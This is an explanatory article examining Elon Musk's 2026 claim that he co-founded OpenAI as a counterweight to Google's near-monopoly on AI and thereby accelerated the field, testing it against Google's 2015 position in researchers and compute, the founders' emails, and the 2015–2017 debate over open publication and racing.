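# Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI was founded to challenge Google and ended up speeding up AI

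## What Musk said in July 2026

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owns one of the main AI companies. In 2015 he helped found another, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which in his view then had close to a monopoly on AI. He added that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up AI, partly because some of its staff later left to start a competitor, Anthropic. He spent about a minute and a half of a long conversation on the subject.

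Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI has since become more like an ordinary business. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei leads the company, which makes the Claude models. Musk launched SpaceXAI in 2023 as xAI. It makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX.

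All four are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They spend much of the money they raise on compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, which people in the field often count in graphics chips (GPUs). In a timeline of its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by early 2017 it knew it would need billions of dollars of compute to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

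### The interview

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Musk for about 90 minutes at Tesla's factory in Texas. It was his first extended interview since SpaceX listed its shares, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. The interview was recorded on 20 July and the magazine published it on 23 July, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

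Musk brought up OpenAI after Minton Beddoes asked whether he had changed his mind about the dangers of AI. She had reminded him that in 2023 he signed a letter asking for a slowdown in AI, and that only a year ago he put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, yet he now seemed relaxed. Musk answered that the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side, since he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same odds of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said, then gave OpenAI as an example of how little anyone can do.

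In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, Musk said that for the longest time he "declined to participate in AI or created OpenAI as essentially a counterweight to Google", because Google then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Anthropic then "spun out of OpenAI", he said, and "it seems like my actions have really accelerated AI". He called Anthropic the current leader in AI and said again that his actions had produced "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention".

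The opening sentence is confused, because founding an AI laboratory is a way of taking part in AI. Musk probably meant that he stayed out of the field, apart from setting up a check on Google, until he started xAI. "Created" also overstates his role somewhat. He had co-founders, including Altman, and he left OpenAI's board a few years after the founding, as Fortune (2023) noted when xAI launched. He was therefore gone before the future founders of Anthropic left. If their departure sped up AI, it was an indirect result of OpenAI's founding, which is presumably why he spoke of knock-on effects.

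Most people have probably seen a shorter version of the remark. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a ten-minute clip, leaves out the sentence in which Musk says his actions "really accelerated AI" and the next one, about his aim. It keeps his comments on the monopoly, the counterweight and the knock-on effects. An online transcript of the clip, on the site CEOInterviews.AI, prints the whole passage but wrongly attributes it to the "Interviewer", Minton Beddoes. She did not create OpenAI, the next line is her own reply ("Well, you've certainly joined the club"), and the summary at the top of the page credits the remarks to Musk. It is best to check the full video before quoting from that transcript.

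### From speed to dominance

A day after publication, one report had already changed the claim. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) opens by saying that one of Musk's early efforts to stop a single company dominating AI "may have done the opposite", which would mean causing such dominance. Musk said that AI had gone faster, not that OpenAI had caused one company to dominate it.

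The same article has the correct version one line earlier, in a subheading about an AI race that OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's split "unintentionally accelerated". But the subheading also says Musk had hoped to slow the race, while in the interview he said only that he had not been trying to accelerate it. Further down, the reporter again describes a race that sped up. GenK's *Elon Musk muốn kiềm chế quyền lực AI của Google* (2026), a Vietnamese report, also refers only to speed. Its headline means roughly that Musk wanted to rein in Google's power over AI and accidentally sped up the race.

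The slip probably came from Musk's aside that Anthropic is now the leader. Leading falls well short of dominance, which means one company holding so large a share of capability, customers or compute that its rivals do not constrain it. Elsewhere in the interview, Musk described strong competition. He thought Anthropic's model Fable was "still clearly the smartest", but that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was getting quite close to it. He saw a good chance that Chinese companies would lead at some point, and he expected Meta to have a leading AI too.

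The difference matters because AI development can speed up as one company's dominance weakens. A monopolist with no close rival can go slowly, while several companies of similar strength have reason to hurry. On Musk's own account, OpenAI succeeded in giving Google competition and AI sped up as a result, whereas on the altered account the plan failed at its one purpose. Someone thinking of founding a new laboratory to check an existing leader would draw nearly opposite lessons from the two accounts.

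### Claims that evidence can settle

Musk's statement breaks down into three claims, and the altered version adds one more:

1. Google had a near-monopoly on AI when OpenAI began. This turns on who employed the leading researchers, who had the compute and who was getting the results around 2015.
2. The founders meant OpenAI to counter Google. What they wrote to each other at the time is better evidence here than what Musk remembers eleven years later.
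3. Founding OpenAI, with Anthropic's later split from it, accelerated AI. To judge this one needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without OpenAI.
4. The result was dominance by one company. Only the altered version contains this claim, and the state of the market in 2026 can confirm or refute it.

Musk's statement about his intentions is hard to separate from the claim about the founders' purpose. He used "counterweight" to mean a laboratory founded so that an existing leader does not stand alone, and such a laboratory might be content to keep pace. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) gives a more competitive account, in which Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because they wanted to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did. If that is right, speed was part of the plan from the start. Musk may still not have wanted the whole field to go faster, but he could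 hardly have been surprised when it did, since a company does not usually slow down when it learns that a rival is trying to beat it.

"Accelerated" can mean two things in this passage. One is that capabilities arrived earlier than they would have, but progress then continued at the same rate as before. Suppose a certain kind of chatbot came out in 2023 but would have come out in 2025 without OpenAI. If every later advance also comes two years early, the world loses two years of preparation time in total. The other meaning is that capabilities improve more each year than they would have, so the lead over a world without OpenAI keeps growing, and so does the loss of preparation time. Evidence for one meaning doesn't necessarily support the other. The release date of a famous product is mainly evidence of earlier arrival. Showing a faster pace requires comparing rates of progress over several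 years with and without OpenAI, and the rates without it can't be observed.

Musk did not say which sense he meant, and "knock-on effects" would fit either. About six weeks earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) made a similar claim, in terms that fit earlier arrival. It opens by suggesting that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the fierce rivalry between those two companies. This suggests that the idea does not depend on Musk's word, though Reuters' claim is narrower than his. Reuters credits the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and one can accept that while doubting that the founding of OpenAI alone made much difference.

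### Musk's interests

Musk is a party to nearly everything he described. He holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which gives him control of SpaceXAI, a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Minton Beddoes suggested to him that, judging by the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, the overwhelming majority of the company's revenue would come from AI. He had also lost a lawsuit against OpenAI in May and planned to appeal. A week before the recording, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the two were still trading insults in public. It therefore suits Musk to recall OpenAI's origins as a public-spirited check on Google. In the interview he complained that a nonprofit he had given money to, which he said should have been open source and "owned by the world", had become a closed company worth $800 billion.

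Musk's praise for Anthropic also has a commercial background. On 9 July, he said he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that nobody else had released a model as good as its best (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). By then Anthropic was a large customer of his. It had agreed in May to lease all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX computing centre in Memphis, for roughly $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to the Star-Telegram's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. By November the possible total had grown to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), which based the figure on Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator.

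Musk's interests do not make the statement false, and some of them conflict. Praising Anthropic helps a customer but also concedes that SpaceXAI is behind. Saying that his own actions accelerated AI is awkward for a man who signed a letter asking for a pause, but it is also flattering, because it puts him at the start of the events that produced modern AI. His account of why he acted in 2015 deserves some weight only where documents from the time support it. His account of the effect on the whole industry deserves less, since he was no better placed than other informed people to know what Google would have done without OpenAI.

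### "Join the club"

Musk concluded from the story that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so one can "be sad about it, or join the club". He had signed the call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and launched xAI that July, so in 2026 he was justifying a choice he had made three years earlier.

Musk has kept to this view since. In a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026, he said that no individual can halt the worldwide competition in AI, so the choice is between watching from outside and taking part. He added that someone who builds the models may be able to correct their course, which is a better reason for taking part than resignation. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation by the WeChat account AGI 2050, contains excerpts from the podcast.

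In its article on the interview, *The Economist* wrote that Musk's optimism "conveniently serves his own interests" and warned that his fatalism "risks being infectious". Grunberg reproduces the warning in *Task*.

Musk's reasoning also has a problem, whatever one thinks of his motive. If all roads lead to acceleration, AI would have sped up without OpenAI, and his actions made little difference. If his actions did make a large difference, then the pace of AI depends on what particular people decide to do, and "you can't do anything about it" is too strong. He could answer that one wealthy founder can add a competitor to a race but can't take the others out of it. That is reasonable, but it supports the view that slowing down requires several companies or governments to act together, not the view that nothing can be done.

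## Google's lead after it bought DeepMind

Three months before the interview, Musk made a stronger version of the monopoly claim while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said on 28 April 2026 that Google had all the field's talent, computers and money in 2015, with "no counterbalance" elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). This version is easier to test than "more or less a monopoly" because one can roughly count researchers and computers.

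Google's lead rested partly on DeepMind, which it had bought in January 2014. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on conversations with more than 80 people, reports that Musk wanted his own laboratory partly because he was angry at losing DeepMind.

### The sale

Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, which few people then took seriously. Hodson describes in *DeepMind and Google* how Hassabis stalled on stage at a conference that August before saying "AGI". Musk met him in 2012. According to Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk explained that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed, and Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind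 so he could watch what it was doing.

A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Musk may therefore have helped interest Google in a purchase he later tried to stop. Metz and colleagues instead attribute Page's interest to a demonstration in which he saw DeepMind's software play Atari video games.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent. He changed his mind when he saw what large companies would pay for researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, published a neural network that recognised objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million. Hinton turned it down and held an auction. DeepMind bid and soon dropped out. Microsoft quit above $30 million,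 came back at $37 million and quit again. Google and Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. Hinton stopped the auction there, while the bids were still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google.

By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused their two conditions, which Google accepted. One banned any military use of DeepMind's technology, and the other put its AGI technology under an independent board of technologists and ethicists.

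Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind. eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014) put the price at about $400 million, Fortune (2023) at $500 million, and Metz and colleagues at $650 million. Even the highest figure was little more than 1% of the $56.5 billion Google had in cash at the time.

Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013 and, with his friend Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop it. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. According to Isaacson, Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and Musk made a profit on his shares but could no longer follow the company's work as an investor.

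### The ethics board

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", writes that it never met again and that Musk thought it was a sham. Google and DeepMind never publicly named its members.

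The 2014 sale's ban on military use did not last either. By July 2026 Google had agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, according to 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about DeepMind's in-house philosopher, Iason Gabriel.

Google's ethics board met only once and was no check on the company, so Musk had some reason to want one outside it. But the dates don't fit Isaacson's account, in which the board's failure led Musk to hold dinners about countering Google, lobby President Obama and finally turn to Altman. Musk saw Obama in May 2015, and Altman emailed Musk about starting an AI project that same month, well before the board met in August. If Metz and colleagues have the date of that meeting right, Musk was already discussing a rival laboratory when he took his seat on the board, which would have given Google a reason not to invite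 him back.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk told the jury that an insult from Page was "the reason OpenAI exists". He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

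Published accounts disagree about when Musk and Page argued. Metz and colleagues place the argument at a party in the Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. The two men argued by a fire pit late into the evening, and other guests moved closer to listen. Isaacson also places it at a birthday party in Napa, but in 2013. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified it happened in 2015. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates a conversation in which Page made much the same argument to 2017, probably because Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the book that recounts it, came out that year.

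The quarrel most likely took place in 2015, since the New York Times reporters spoke to two of the guests and Musk gave the same year under oath. But Musk and Page had argued about AI for years and may have had much the same quarrel twice. A quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind, but OpenAI, which it supposedly led to, wasn't founded until two years later. A quarrel in July 2015 would have come only months before OpenAI's launch, but Musk and Altman had been discussing the idea since May, so Page's insult may have hardened Musk's resolve but can't have been the origin of the plan.

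*At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that Page has not commented on the story, so we know his views only through other people. In the New York Times reporters' account, he predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best one winning. In the version that Tech Policy Press quotes, he called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome if people did not try to stop or enslave digital minds. Someone who expects humans to lose that competition would find this alarming, but neither version has Page saying that human extinction would be fine. That harsher version comes from Musk, who told it to a jury in a case where looking like humanity's defender helped him.

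The friendship may also have ended because Musk recruited Sutskever, by then one of Google's top scientists, to OpenAI. Musk testified that Page refused ever to speak to him again after that. Page had earlier praised Musk in public, telling a TED audience that going to Mars "to back up humanity" was a worthy goal. Musk has since softened a little, acknowledging in October 2026 that Page might be right about exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes (Fraga, 2026, *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*).

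### Researchers

Google owned two of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, emailed Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks. Google had submitted 83, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next with 20 to 30 each.

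By this measure Google was about three or four times as large as its nearest rival, but those four universities together had submitted 80 to 120 papers, as many as Google or more. In another email that day, Karpathy wrote that Google owned about a third of all research. That is doubtful given his own count, because the four universities would then have had at least another third, leaving only about a third for every other company and university. The count also comes from two years after OpenAI's founding, and Google had kept hiring in the meantime, so its share in 2015 was probably no larger.

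Google also couldn't keep its people by outbidding everyone. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk what competitors were paying. Facebook's lab had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and another Facebook employee was earning $800,000. The researcher Brockman considered the best at Google Brain was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

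Facebook had expertise as well as money. Yann LeCun, who ran its laboratory, had helped develop one of the field's most important kinds of neural network (The New York Times, 2018). Google also could not have had all the talent, since OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, hired Sutskever away from it.

### Compute

Google's lead looks largest in chips. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman an estimate of how many GPUs the main laboratories had. OpenAI has published the email.

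| Laboratory | GPUs, July 2017 | Multiple of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | about 167 |
| Facebook | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 |
| OpenAI | 600 | 1 |

By these numbers, Google Brain had five to seven times as many GPUs as Facebook. Sutskever knew OpenAI's total, but his figures for Google Brain and Facebook were a competitor's estimates. He was also asking for money to expand to 5,000 GPUs, which gave him a reason to make the gap look wide. He wrote that Google Brain had "an order of magnitude or two" more than anyone, meaning 10 to 100 times as many, but his figure for Facebook contradicts that. However, he counted only GPUs, and Google also had its own AI chips, called TPUs. He gave no figures for Microsoft or Baidu.

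These numbers describe 2017, which is the bigger problem for Musk's claim. Sutskever said in the same email that until very recently nobody could make many GPUs work together to speed up an experiment, so universities had the same "effective compute" as industry. A month earlier he had told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Previously, a large cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which he did not think was a great advantage. If he was right, Google's extra chips gave it much less of an advantage in 2015 than in 2017.

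Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu could also have bought chips on this scale, though a university or a small nonprofit could not. Sutskever expected the equipment for OpenAI's 4,400 additional GPUs to cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 per GPU. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would cost roughly $270 million, less than half of what Google reportedly offered for DeepMind. This estimate is crude because it omits electricity and staff, but it suggests that Google was ahead because it had decided to spend the money sooner.

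### Results

Google's most famous result of the period was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. According to Metz and colleagues, about 200 million people watched, and most researchers had thought such a win was another ten years away. Google's compute helped DeepMind, which by Sutskever's estimate rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, more than eight times as many as OpenAI owned in mid-2017. So a large cluster was already very useful for some kinds of research, whatever Sutskever said about the field as a whole. But the match took place three months after OpenAI's launch, so it can't have been a reason for founding it.

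Other laboratories had major results too. Hinton and his students were at a university when they built the network that set off the bidding for researchers. In December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, a Microsoft team won the leading image recognition contest. In 2017 Facebook published a way to train one large image model across 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, which helped to make big clusters useful. That August, a program from OpenAI, which had 55 employees in July, beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2.

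Google also published much of its research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, and any competitor could build on it. Karpathy told Musk that a laboratory can copy a published advance almost at once. He was warning that Google would copy OpenAI, but OpenAI could copy Google just as easily.

### How close this came to a monopoly

Google was the strongest company in AI in 2015, probably by a wide margin. It did not have a monopoly on researchers or results, and its rivals constrained it. Baidu's bids made Google pay $44 million for three people, and Facebook's interest in DeepMind made it harder for Google to refuse the founders' conditions. The description "more or less a monopoly" is closest to true for compute, but the evidence for that is from 2017, and Facebook had a substantial share.

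Musk's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that he feared a future monopoly. Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. As that continued, universities would fall behind and Google's cash would matter more. But the trend favoured every company that could afford the chips, so the more likely danger was that a few very rich companies would control AI, and OpenAI would soon need money on their scale too.

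## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other in 2015 is now public. Musk's lawyers filed many of the emails as evidence when he sued the company, and OpenAI published others in its defence. Two opposing legal teams therefore chose what outsiders can read, and the founders' phone calls and dinners are mostly unrecorded. But nobody wrote these messages with a trial in mind, so they are better evidence of what the founders wanted than the founders' later statements.

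### Altman's proposal

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman, who was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young companies, emailed Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expected to attract many of the 50 or so best people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while the staff would earn what people at a start-up earn if it succeeds. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to the copy of the exchange in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

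So the earliest surviving document supports Musk's claim that OpenAI was a response to Google, although it was Altman who made the case.

Altman decided that nobody could prevent AI, but his argument overlooks the question of when it would arrive. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable can still care a great deal whether it comes in ten years or twenty, and a well-funded new competitor could change the date. Neither man raised this in the public emails. In 2026 Musk was still reasoning in much the same way when he said that he could not stop AI and might as well take part.

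Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the project to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Roughly, he meant that many people would each have AI working for them, so no single organisation would have all of AI's power. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View.

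Altman proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, himself, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Researchers would get a competitive salary plus shares in YC, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman was also preparing a letter about regulation and suggested holding it back until the project was under way. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

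Altman's plan was contradictory because it was meant to spread power among individuals but gave five men from the technology industry the final say. That might have been reasonable as a temporary arrangement, but he did not describe how it would end. Before OpenAI had any staff, he also wanted it to build the *first* general AI, which supports the account in Axios that the founders set out to beat Google and Hassabis to AGI.

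### Money, neutrality and the launch

Altman first asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk texted back that they had to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told Musk he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

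By 20 November Altman was proposing a different list of governors, a board of Musk, Sutskever and himself, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to that rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he thought that paying people partly in YC shares confused their incentives. He wrote that it would probably be better "to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. The founders did not adopt the idea in 2015, but his suggestion is awkward for the lawsuit he later brought, in which he accused his co-founders of betraying a nonprofit by adding a company to it.

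Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He hoped that OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and move the discussion towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". He also thought neutrality was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. The people he wanted to hire mostly worked for large companies or universities, and many would have been put off by an organisation that presented itself as an attack on their employers or friends.

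Musk liked the draft but wanted a figure much bigger than its $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. His reference to Facebook's spending does not fit well with his later statement that Google had all the money in AI.

The founders announced $1 billion in funding, mainly to persuade researchers that the new laboratory would survive, but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI received far less than $1 billion. Musk eventually gave $38 million, according to the figure used at the trial. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes from November 2017, which record Musk's complaint that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had contributed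 nothing. If Musk's percentage was right, OpenAI had raised about $55 million by then.

Musk cared a lot about the announcement's opening lines. On 8 December he told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and he sent his own version, which said OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible so that its power "is not overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman shortened this to a belief that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". On 11 December the founders published a version that was milder still, in which they called AI an extension of individual human wills that should be "broadly and evenly distributed". A reader who had not seen the drafts could easily take this for a general wish to share a useful technology and miss the founders' concern about who would hold power.

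The announcement named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company whose goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not mention Google, but it warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly.

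Two hours before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind, which Google owned, was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it", and that its people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding staff had accepted $175,000, and OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch, in return for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. On the afternoon of the launch, Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but that if they kept attracting the best people, "OpenAI will prevail."

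The founders promised much less in OpenAI's legal papers than in the announcement. They registered OpenAI in Delaware that month, and its certificate of incorporation states in a few lines that its purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Nobody was to gain privately from the corporation, and its property was permanently dedicated to these purposes. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" gave the directors a lot of discretion over what to open source. The certificate has no provision on safety, on competition with Google or on who should control an AGI.

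### Private and public aims

| Aim | Private messages, 2015–16 | Launch announcement | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AGI before Google | Yes, from the first email | No | No |
| Keep power over AI from concentrating | Yes | Only by implication | No |
| Make AI safe | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Share the benefits widely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish research and code | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | "When applicable" |

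The founders kept their aim of countering Google more private than any other. They had good reasons to leave it out of the announcement, because they were recruiting from Google and wanted other laboratories to work with them. OpenAI was not entirely frank in describing itself as neutral while its leaders talked privately about beating Google, but its public aims seem to have been sincere, since Altman and Musk also wrote about safety and spreading power in their private messages. They seem to have seen these as the reasons Google should not be the first to build advanced AI.

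Musk's private messages from OpenAI's first months are even more competitive. In February 2016 he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" probably went above 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have a "high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that important researchers would notice. Three days later he wrote to Brockman that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

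That April, Musk gave a calmer version in reply to a *New York Times* reporter's question, which an aide had passed on to him. He wrote that it was wise to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and the others had created OpenAI for this reason. In September 2017, during the negotiations over who would run the company, Sutskever and Brockman stated the goal in almost the same way. In a message that Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, they wrote that OpenAI existed to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create one.

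Musk's memory of OpenAI's purpose is mostly right. "Counterweight" is a fair word for a laboratory meant to keep one company from controlling AI, though it makes the project sound too passive, since Altman wanted to build AGI first and Musk wanted to prevail. Musk's statement that he did not intend to accelerate AI is harder to judge. Nothing in the published emails suggests that any founder wanted the whole field to go faster. But the founders wanted their own laboratory to go as fast as it could, in a field where everyone watched everyone else, and they seem not to have considered how Google might respond beyond trying to hire their staff.

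### Openness as protection against dominance

The founders' main idea for preventing dominance was to give AI away. A laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret can build each one on the last and pull further ahead, until nobody can check what it does. If a strong competitor publishes its discoveries, smaller groups can start from them, reducing the secretive laboratory's advantage. Eventually many people and organisations have AI of about the same strength. Brockman explained in March 2016, while preparing answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

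Altman used the same reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched. He said that most people are good and together can contain those who are not, so he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad one. He thought this was safer than having a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

One weakness of openness is that Google could also copy OpenAI's published work, as Karpathy later warned Musk, and run it on far more chips. Publishing research can help Google's rivals catch up in knowledge, but it does little to help them match its compute.

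The more serious objection came from people who were worried about safety. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, published an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development. He imagined two scientists, one careful and one careless. The careless one can build a powerful AI sooner by not spending years making sure that it behaves well. The best hope is that the careful scientist has a large lead and uses it for testing. But if she publishes her designs before the tests are done, her rival can download them and switch the system on.

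Alexander thought openness made sense in some cases. If AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, the main danger is that somebody will have the only powerful AI, and sharing it is a sensible precaution. If AI goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it (a "hard takeoff") and is difficult to control, sharing it is dangerous. Alexander thought the second case more likely, but OpenAI's founders had effectively bet on the first.

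The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had influenced Musk's views on AI, examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated openness about source code and scientific results from openness about safety methods, goals and capabilities. In the short term, he expected most kinds of openness to do good by spreading useful knowledge. He worried about the period just before advanced AI arrives. Sharing code and science would bring competitors closer together, and in a close race a laboratory may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows its work or reduces performance. A laboratory with a two-year lead could stop for a year to test its system and still be first. If openness had cut that lead to one month, it would lose to a competitor that skipped the year of testing. Bostrom accepted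 that openness might reduce the chance of a small group keeping AI's benefits to itself, but he more clearly favoured openness about safety methods and goals.

The founders heard this objection almost immediately. On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email from someone whose name is blacked out in the court record. The sender linked to Alexander's essay and warned that publishing everything "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

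Sutskever largely agreed with Alexander. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

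This was a sensible answer to the danger that Alexander described, but it gave up most of the protection against dominance. If OpenAI stopped publishing as it approached AGI, outsiders would lose access just when a leader's advantage mattered most. The public would then have to trust OpenAI's directors to share the benefits, much as it would have had to trust Google's. The remark about recruitment suggests that Sutskever valued openness partly because good researchers like to publish.

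Still, the founders did not entirely hide their reservations. Brockman planned to tell *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the wording. The release rule that Altman had proposed for the bylaws in November 2015 reflected the same caution. When Musk complained in 2026 that OpenAI should have been open source, he left out an exception he had agreed to three weeks after the launch.

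Bostrom's point about leads also applies to Musk's claim about acceleration. A counterweight shortens the leader's lead, and publishing research shortens it further. Close rivals have reason to hurry, so faster development was a foreseeable effect of the plan. Within a week of the launch, people outside OpenAI were warning about something close to this.

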